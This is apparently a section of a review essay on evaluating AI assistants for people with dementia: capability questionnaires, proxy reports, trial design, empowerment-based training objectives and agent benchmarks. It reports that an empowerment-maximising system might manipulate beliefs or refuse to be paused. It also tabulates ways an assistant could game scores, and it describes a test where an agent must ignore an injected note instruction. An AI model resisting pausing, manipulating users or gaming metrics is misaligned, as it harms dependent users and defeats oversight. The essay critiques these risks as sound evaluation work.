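Two studies cited in *What does a "good life" mean for people living with dementia?* found ICECAP-O valid and reliable when people with mild or moderate dementia answered for themselves. "Valid" here mostly means that the scores agree with other measures as expected. In *Quality of Life of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* (Makai, Beckebans and colleagues, 2014), for example, staff answered for 95 residents in Germany, and the scores correlated at 0.72 with a health questionnaire and 0.53 with an index of everyday tasks such as washing and getting out of bed.

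Agreement of this kind is weaker support than it seems, because a questionnaire about capability should give different results from one about functioning when people have options they don't use. A very high correlation might mean that respondents answered both in the same way.

How people arrive at their answers is better evidence. In *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer’s disease*, Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people with mild or moderate dementia to think aloud while they completed four questionnaires. Participants made errors on 18.3% of the ICECAP-O questions and 13.7% of those in a related capability measure for end-of-life care, compared with 8.4% and 5.1% on two questionnaires about health and current functioning. About half of the 82 errors were failures to understand the question, and only four were failures to recall something.

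Thirteen of the 21 errors on ICECAP-O came from the question about doing things that make you feel valued, so the result is less discouraging than the overall figure suggests. On the other four questions, people made 8 errors in 92 answers, or 8.7%, about the same rate as on the better-known dementia questionnaire. One participant replied that they didn't particularly want to be valued. Rewording the question about feeling valued might remove much of the difference.

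Rewording the question won't remove all of the confusion, since Kinchin and colleagues also saw people mix up what they could do with what they did. They suggest tying the question to a recent experience. An interviewer might say, "You stayed at home last Sunday. If you had wanted to go to your daughter's, could you have gone?"

Measuring independence takes particular care when the person has an assistant. One participant rated their independence highly despite needing a lot of help, and the researchers recorded this as a discrepancy. But the participant may have considered the question carefully and taken independence to mean being in charge of the help. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking twice, once about life with the assistant and once about life without it.

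### When a relative answers instead

People with dementia usually rate their own lives higher than their carers do. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) combined 96 studies in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*. The gap was about half a standard deviation when carers gave their own opinion, and about a quarter when they tried to answer as the person would. When carers gave their own opinion, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia and 1.28 in severe dementia, although the figure for severe dementia comes from only four comparisons.

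When people with dementia and their carers disagree, neither has to be wrong. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with others their age, while carers compared them with how they used to be. A capability theorist has some use for both comparisons, since the carer may remember options that the person no longer misses.

Carers rate some parts of a person's life lower than they expect the person would, and other parts higher. Silarova, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility, validity and reliability of the ASCOT-Proxy and ASCOT-Carer among unpaid carers*, had 313 carers answer each ASCOT question about the person with dementia twice, once with their own view and once as they thought the person would answer. Only 42% thought the person was ideally clean and comfortable, but 71% expected the person to say so. Carers were more positive about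 dignity, where 72% saw no unmet need and 58% thought the person would agree.

People with dementia and their family carers agree most about what others can see. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* reports that their agreement was highest on mobility, and that they gave the same answer about usual activities only 36% of the time. Options a person has but doesn't use are harder to see than either, so a carer's report is probably least reliable on these options, which a capability measure is meant to capture.

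Care staff are an alternative, and *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life* mentions a provisional recommendation to prefer them to relatives for ICECAP-O in care homes, although the questionnaire was not designed for either group. In the German nursing home, male staff gave an average score of 0.52 and female staff 0.65. Only 11 staff members rated all 95 residents, so one or two people may account for the difference, but that possibility is also a reason for caution.

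These gaps are large enough to hide the effect of an assistant. On ICECAP-O, people with dementia rated themselves 0.67 on average, while their carers rated them 0.56. If a trial began with a woman's own answers and switched to her daughter's when she got worse, the switch alone could lower her score by 0.11. That would cancel more than half of the benefit of the bus journeys in the earlier example. Researchers should therefore collect both reports from the start and never combine them into a single series.

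### What quality-adjusted life years leave out

Health services usually compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. An economist multiplies each year of life by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Two years at 0.7 make 1.4 QALYs. The weight commonly comes from EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. If an assistant gives a woman the means to visit her daughter but she chooses to stay at home, her five answers may be the same as before.

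ICECAP-O scores can't simply replace that weight, because a score of zero means no capability, not death. Flynn and colleagues tried to place death on the ICECAP-O scale by asking people whether each of 16 described lives was worth living. Their statistical method assumes that anyone might sometimes prefer death to a bad enough life. Only 26% of respondents clearly fitted the method's assumptions, and at least 14% clearly did not, including people who regard every life as worth living. The same poor state could be rated better or worse than death depending on the mix of respondents. So ICECAP-O can show that one assistant does more for its users than another, but not whether either is worth more than a drug that prolongs life. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* notes that the Dutch health care institute recommends using an ICECAP measure alongside EQ-5D in long-term care, which avoids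 the problem by keeping the two results separate.

A recent model for dementia technologies shows how a QALY analysis would evaluate an assistant. In *Assessing technologies in dementia care*, Fu, Handels and colleagues (2026) use ten states: death, and each combination of three stages of dementia with three care settings (no formal care, home care and a nursing home). People move between the states with certain probabilities, and each state has a quality of life and a cost. A technology can change the quality of life or the hours of care within a state, or slow the move to a more intensive setting. One of the three technologies they have in mind is an AI agent that guides people with dementia through cooking.

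The model would not easily distinguish that agent from one that orders ready-made dinners. Both might help a person stay at home longer, and ordering might save the family more time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out user autonomy, along with privacy and some other kinds of value.

They also assume that a technology works only while people use it, and that anyone who stops is then in the same state as someone who never had it. This is sensible in that it keeps the model from counting benefits that have worn off. But it also rules out the possibility that people lose skills by using the technology, so the model can miss lasting harm.

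### Designing a trial

A trial of the tablet app FindMyApps provides a useful precedent. *FindMyApps compared with usual tablet use to promote social health* (Neal, Ettema and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 150 people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, each paired with a carer, to either the app with training or an ordinary tablet with more basic training. After three months, the people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment who had the app did no better on ASCOT or social participation, but their carers felt more competent. The app could easily have looked like a success for everybody if the trial had had no comparison group or had relied only on carers' reports.

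A trial of an assistant should likewise compare it with something a family could really have instead, such as an ordinary tablet or a few more hours of home care. It also needs to last longer than three months, which is too short for much skill to fade. A longer trial costs more and loses more participants. The FindMyApps trial lost 22 of its 150 pairs in three months. At the same rate, only about 80 would remain after a year, and the people who drop out may be those whose condition is getting worse fastest.

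Participants should help to choose what the trial measures. Crowther and Leach (2025), in *‘I just want to be able to dance’*, held conversations with 67 people with dementia and family carers in England. People talked about staying connected and having a life beyond dementia. They also talked about having chances to help others and being free of stigma, which neither questionnaire covers directly. Carers needn't choose for participants, since Meiland, Innes and colleagues (2017), in *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia*, cite evidence that people can express consistent preferences even in advanced dementia. Each participant could name two or three activities at the start, and the researchers would track those alongside a few questions that everyone answers.

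Researchers can test people's options in a trial as well as ask about them in a questionnaire. Suppose 50 people with the assistant and 50 without it say that they would like to go dancing. The researchers reserve a place for each of them at a local dance and leave the preparations and the journey to the person and their usual help. In each group, 30 people accept. Of these, 24 (80%) get there with the assistant and 15 (50%) get there without it. The comparison leaves out the 20 people in each group who decline, so their choice doesn't count against the assistant.

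This comes closer to observing a capability than counting outings does, but an assistant may influence who accepts, for instance by talking people into it. The two sets of 30 would then no longer be alike, so the researchers should also report attendance among all 50, which is 48% against 30%.

People who have given up on dancing may decline every time, even if they still value it. To test this, the researchers could take willing participants to a dance once, with all the help they need, and repeat the ordinary offer a month later. If many who had declined now accept, their earlier answers understated how much they value dancing.

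**A period without the assistant.** At the start and again after a year, the assistant's users and a comparison group without it would each try a familiar task unaided, with somebody standing by. Suppose both groups can manage 8 of the 10 steps in making tea at the start. A year later, the comparison group manages 6, while the assistant's users manage 9 with it and 5 without it. Illness then accounts for two of the three steps the users lost, and reliance on the assistant for the third. Without the comparison group, the assistant would appear to have caused the loss of all three. If its users were tested only with it switched on, no loss would appear. The results would also test the assumption in Fu and colleagues' model that people who stop using a technology are no worse off than people who never had it.

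Researchers shouldn't switch off medicine reminders or alarms to run these tests. They can instead ask the person to show what they would do if a reminder failed, or record what happened during a real failure. The people who score the tests shouldn't know which participants normally have an assistant, since the participants themselves will know.

Researchers should report the trial's results separately for each dimension, so that readers can see whether people gained security but lost control. Averages can hide losses even within one dimension. If half of the users go up one level on control and half go down one, the average stays the same, so researchers should also report how many people moved in each direction.

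Testing each dimension separately raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent dimensions and the usual 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Single questions can also miss small changes. Rand and colleagues mention two trials that used one ASCOT question each and found no effect, perhaps partly because four levels leave little room for change. Researchers can limit both problems by naming one or two main dimensions in advance and recruiting enough people to detect a change in them.

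### Weights and the burden on participants

Somebody may still want a single figure, for example to choose between two products for the same budget. The choice of weights then matters a good deal, as the two sets of ICECAP-O values show, and so does whose weights they are. The German nursing-home study used British values because no German ones existed, and *Purpose in life as a predictor of capability well-being among older adults* applies British values to people in Thailand. None of these values came specifically from people with dementia. A trial that reports a total should give it under at least two sets of weights and say whether the ranking of the products changes. If it does, the buyers have to decide for themselves which losses to accept.

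Measuring takes effort from people who may have little to spare. Participants in Kinchin and colleagues' study needed about seven minutes for ICECAP-O, but the whole interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They hesitated more as it went on, and one was too tired to finish. Questions about lost independence upset some of them. Others were glad to speak, as one put it, "while I can still tell you what I want". Several 15-minute visits would be kinder than one long interview and would probably produce better answers. *Supporting the involvement of older adults with complex needs* argues for offering different formats and amounts of support. ASCOT already has easy-read versions for people with learning disabilities and for older people, though Rand and colleagues found no study that had used either.

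The assistant could collect some of the data itself, such as how many prompts a user needs to make tea. Users would then have fewer questions to answer, but the data would show only what users do rather than what they are able to do, and the company that makes the assistant would hold the evidence used to evaluate it. An outside researcher should keep the records and ask the questions, and participants should be able to stop answering without losing the assistant.

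## Testing and training models to support capabilities

A trial with users can take a year or more, but developers may change a model every few weeks. They therefore also need measures they can compute during training or check before each release.

### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options a user has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible rules has to use it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the rules, which amount to this:

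- **Anonymity:** any single option gives as much freedom as any other single option.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

It follows that a larger set always gives more freedom, whatever it contains. Suppose an assistant could give a woman either lunch with her daughter and an evening at her choir, or a choice of forty radio stations. The comparison takes three steps:

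1. Lunch alone equals station 1 alone (anonymity). Add the choir to both, and lunch plus the choir equals station 1 plus the choir (independence).
2. The choir alone equals station 2 alone. Add station 1 to both, and the choir plus station 1 equals two stations. Lunch plus the choir therefore also equals two stations.
3. Stations 2 and 3 together beat station 2 alone (strict monotonicity). Add station 1 to both, and three stations beat two, so they also beat lunch plus the choir.

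The other 37 stations only widen the gap, so an assistant trained to maximise the count would give her the radio. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle naive.

Foster shows that anonymity causes most of the problem. Relaxing the other two rules allows a ceiling, so that options beyond, say, the fifth add nothing. Forty stations would then be no better than five, but five stations would still rank above lunch and the choir. Anonymity makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about the options except that they differ, and an assistant usually knows more than that.

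Foster also discusses a method that considers several preferences a person might turn out to have. One set of options gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every such preference. A forty-first station adds nothing if the woman would never like it best, while a lift to lunch can count even in a week when she doesn't want to go. The method leaves many pairs of sets unranked, and somebody has to decide which preferences she might have. A developer who inferred them only from her recent choices would leave out a preference for going to lunch, because she has refused for two months.

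### Empowerment as a training objective

In machine learning, empowerment is the influence that a person's actions have on future states. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005 for a single agent. In symbols, the empowerment of someone in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. If a man has four buttons that reliably do four different things, his empowerment over one press is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons switch on the same lamp, it is 0.

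*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes how researchers adapted the empowerment measure for helping people. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed that a robot should keep its human's empowerment high, as part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward, approximating it by the variety of end states the person could reach. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase the effect of the person's actions without inferring what the person wanted. Their measure, effective empowerment, depends on how the person actually acts rather than on the best way they could act.

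Earlier studies had mostly used simple grid worlds or video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's next action, so a person typing something predictable has little effective empowerment. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable parts and then stop. To make training examples, they cut existing programs at random points and kept the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, was above a chosen threshold. In the version they tested on people, the threshold was about 6% (2⁻⁴) for the whole continuation.

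Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained one that suggested at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained one more. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. These results concern preference and convenience, not whether the programmers could solve more problems.

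Ellis and colleagues measured success with a simulated programmer, the language model Gemma 3. On 554 competition problems, their method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. But Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistant had learned to predict the same model it later helped. The method still performed better when a different model simulated the programmer, which makes this less of a worry.

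In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure human power by the goals people could attain. Their system favours actions that increase this power but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. After testing it in a small grid world, they expect it to offer people many options but not an overwhelming number, which would suit a user who struggles to choose from a long list.

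They also note that, as a side effect, the system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it, if doing so increased total human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists the same effects and leaves open whether they are undesirable. They are plainly undesirable for a dependent user, who needs to be able to switch the assistant off and may have nobody else to correct a false belief.

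### Value, thresholds and noisy actions

Mutual information doesn't measure what the results are worth. A lamp with sixteen colours can give a man 4 bits of empowerment, while an emergency call button gives him at most 1. The measure also has no threshold, so enough control over the lamp can make up for having no way to call for help in the overall score.

A man can have full empowerment without getting what he intends. Suppose one button calls his daughter, another plays the radio, and a fault swaps them. His presses still determine the result completely, so he has 1 bit of empowerment with or without the fault. More generally, *Goal Revelation* notes that relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while a decoder's success rate falls to zero. Most people would notice the swap and adapt, but someone with dementia might not.

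Impairment often makes a person's actions less reliable. If a man with a tremor hits the wrong one of two buttons a quarter of the time, his empowerment is

1 − H(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

where H is the uncertainty that his errors create. Suppose there is enough money to give two more buttons either to him or to a neighbour with steady hands. The neighbour would go from 1 bit to 2. The man would go from 0.19 to 0.79, if he still missed a quarter of the time and hit each wrong button equally often. Maximising the total therefore favours the neighbour, which repeats the fault Sen found in utilitarian sums: the person who gets less out of a resource receives less of it. The measure does better with a device that steadies the man's hand, because that would take him from 0.19 bits to 1.

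Ellis and colleagues' method has a different problem with noise. It treats unpredictable text as a sign that the person is making an important choice. If a man whose stroke has affected his language types a jumble of letters, the next letter is hard to predict, so the assistant would stop when he most needed help.

Predictable actions can also be important. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that act automatically when they can predict what the person would do. If a woman has declined Sunday lunch eight times, her next "no" is very predictable, and such an assistant would send it without asking her.

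### Three tests of behaviour

Developers can also test how a finished model behaves. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) covers six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. Language models simulate the users' messages and score the assistants' answers. The assistants in the original study gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall.

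In the test of encouraging learning, a simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a topic such as overfitting in statistics but doesn't want the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives useful background and support without giving the answer away, which is close to scaffolding. But because the user has asked for guidance, a high score shows that a model can scaffold on request, not that it can tell when scaffolding is appropriate and when a user needs a direct answer, as a blind man does when he asks how much his gas bill is.

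Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to build a system that offers support without encouraging dependency. They scored each reply with the formula

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Manir and Oates trained four small language models to rate the four qualities from 1 to 5. The system estimates how vulnerable the user is and writes five possible replies, one of them more cautiously if the user seems vulnerable. It then sends the reply with the highest U. Manir and Oates built their 2,000 training and test conversations from templates.

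On 200 test conversations, the system's average U was 0.41. The same model scored 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and 0.34 after preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse replies). About four-fifths of the 0.25 gain over supervised fine-tuning came from less coercion. The dependency rating fell only from 2.33 to 2.30, so the system did little about the problem the project aimed to address.

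The same four models also chose the replies and graded them, which can raise the scores even if the replies are no better. If five replies are equally good and the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.22, the highest-scoring reply will be about 0.26 above the average. A human check would help, but Manir and Oates had only one person compare 24 pairs of replies. That person preferred the new system's reply in 14 pairs, and chance alone would produce 14 or more about 27% of the time. Manir and Oates also used ten real emotional-support conversations, but only to test the fine-tuned model, so the full system remains untested on them.

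*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) uses 18 scripted episodes to test whether an agent that coordinates home care stays within its authority and follows tasks through. In one, the agent must not contact the resident's family because she has withdrawn her consent. In another, no service is available, and the agent has to keep the task open rather than treat it as done. In a third, the agent must ignore an instruction in a note to change the authorised contact.

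Medda and Gong's full system passed all 18 episodes. A simple system that responded to each event with a fixed action passed 2, and a planner without lasting memory or permission checks passed 1. The episodes test for memory, permission checks and follow-up, which the simpler systems lacked, so the comparison favored the full system. Medda and Gong also fixed the agent's proposed actions in advance and used mock tools, so no language model had to interpret anything a resident said. They claim only that the design meets its own requirements.

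Removing one part at a time was more informative. Without permission checks, the system passed 13 episodes and attempted five forbidden actions. Without its memory of unfinished tasks, it passed 12 and lost all six tasks it should have kept open.

| Study | Whose requests or situations | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | 18 programmers, and simulated ones | The programmers, and automatic tests of the code |
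| *HumanAgencyBench* | Simulated users | A language model |
| Manir and Oates | Conversations built from templates | Four small language models, and one person for 24 pairs |
| Medda and Gong | 18 scripted episodes | A fixed rule for each episode |

Nobody in these tests relied on the assistant in daily life. Dependent users could write some of the test cases and grade the answers, and they might well disagree with the current graders. Manir and Oates subtract points for dependency, for example, but a man who dictates all his letters may want an assistant he can depend on.

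### How an assistant could score well without helping

| Measure | What could raise the score without benefiting the user |
|---|---|
| Number of options | The assistant reads out more radio stations |
| Empowerment | It gives the user control over details that don't matter to them, such as the colour of a lamp |
| Effective empowerment | It stops asking "Are you sure?", so that every slip has a lasting effect |
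| *HumanAgencyBench*'s learning test | It withholds answers from anyone who sounds like a student |
| Manir and Oates's formula | It adds phrases the graders like, such as "it's entirely your choice" |
| Medda and Gong's episodes | Its developers write a special rule for each published episode |

A developer can limit these problems by using different graders for training and testing, and replacing some test cases before each release. Ordinary preference training probably won't correct them. According to *Who's in Charge?*, even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred answers with more potential to disempower the user.

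### Reward, constraint or audit standard

A developer could use capabilities as a reward for the model to maximise, as a constraint on a model that otherwise follows preferences, or as a standard by which people audit the product.

To use capabilities as a reward, the developer has to combine them into one number, which allows the trade-offs that London and Heidari wanted to avoid. They point out that some followers of Kant think respect for people rules such trade-offs out. In Manir and Oates's formula, for example, four extra points of supportiveness add 1.4, which more than offsets one extra point of coercion. Training a model to maximise a score also makes the score's flaws matter more, because training reinforces whatever raises it.

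A constraint avoids such trades. Let P(a) be how much the user would prefer action a, let L_k(a) be the level of basic capability k that the action would leave her with, and let θ_k be the threshold. The assistant would then

maximise P(a), subject to L_k(a) ≥ min(θ_k, L_k now) for every k

The action must not push her below a threshold or, if she is already below it, make her position worse. Suppose she asks the assistant to reduce her bills. Cancelling her phone line might save the most, but it would leave her unable to call anyone, so the assistant has to look for savings elsewhere. Turning down lunch satisfies the constraint because she could still go next week. The constraint limits how the assistant carries out a request, so if she knowingly asks it to cancel the line, the limits on paternalism apply instead.

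Medda and Gong's system has the same structure. It first rules out every action that fails a check on consent, authority or data quality, then ranks the rest. Saving staff time can therefore never make up for missing consent.

Constraints give the assistant no reason to improve anything, so it could turn down a user's lunch invitations every week for years without offering to arrange a lift. The developer would have to add positive instructions, such as offering help with a journey the user has stopped making. The levels L_k are also hard to estimate from a conversation. A few rules that a program can check, such as never removing a user's only means of contact, would probably be more reliable than ten estimated scores.

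An audit leaves the hardest judgements to people, which fits London and Heidari's caution against automating compliance with their criteria. A program can check whether a resident has withdrawn consent, but not whether she still has a life worth choosing by her own values. An audit can also look at who benefits. London and Heidari warn that a mass-market product could assist many people already well off and miss those with less, which a good average score would hide.

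### An audit by conversion factors

Ratti and Graves propose auditing which conversion factors users need to benefit from a system and how its design takes those factors into account. They show why this matters with a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from how much had been spent on their care. It wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable guide to need only among people who can get care, and the designers had in effect assumed that everybody could.

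The audit takes place inside the company and has four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the system, from its purpose and data to its final tests.
2. Software flags the passages that deal with conversion factors or take them for granted.
3. Ethicists or social scientists analyse those passages and work out whom the system might exclude.
4. They discuss the results with the developers, for example in a workshop, with the aim of changing the design.

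Ratti and Graves illustrate this with an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose who gets them. The designers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless people often don't. The designers may also leave out scanned records because these are full of errors, even though such records may come from poorer areas. A missing test result could mean that a patient ignored medical advice, had no transport to the clinic, or tested themselves carefully at home without reporting it. If the company judges success by patients' own glucose tests, it also assumes that patients have a knowledge of their health that few of them do.

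The same questions apply to an assistant that uses voice prompts to guide people with dementia through making tea. The designers may have tested the voice in a quiet room, but users have to hear it over a boiling kettle. Their data may come mostly from people who finished the task, because those who found the prompts confusing stopped using the assistant. A design team could fix some of these problems with simple changes, such as making the voice wait until the kettle has boiled.

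Ratti and Graves don't report trying the audit on a real product. The software can flag only what the developers wrote down, and a company can ignore its own auditors. Dependent users should take part in the workshop, since they are likely to spot assumptions that the developers and ethicists would miss. If a basic capability depends on the product, an outside auditor should also see the results. A design audit can't show that anyone is able to do more, so it doesn't replace a trial.

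A full audit before every model update would be too slow. In Medda and Gong's design, a change to the model, its rules or its tools suspends automatic actions until the system passes the relevant tests again. As a compromise based on this design, a developer could run a short set of behavioural tests after each update and repeat the full audit when the assistant takes on a new task or reaches a new group of users. For example, an assistant designed for people who have trouble remembering steps would need another audit before the company sold it to people who have trouble speaking.
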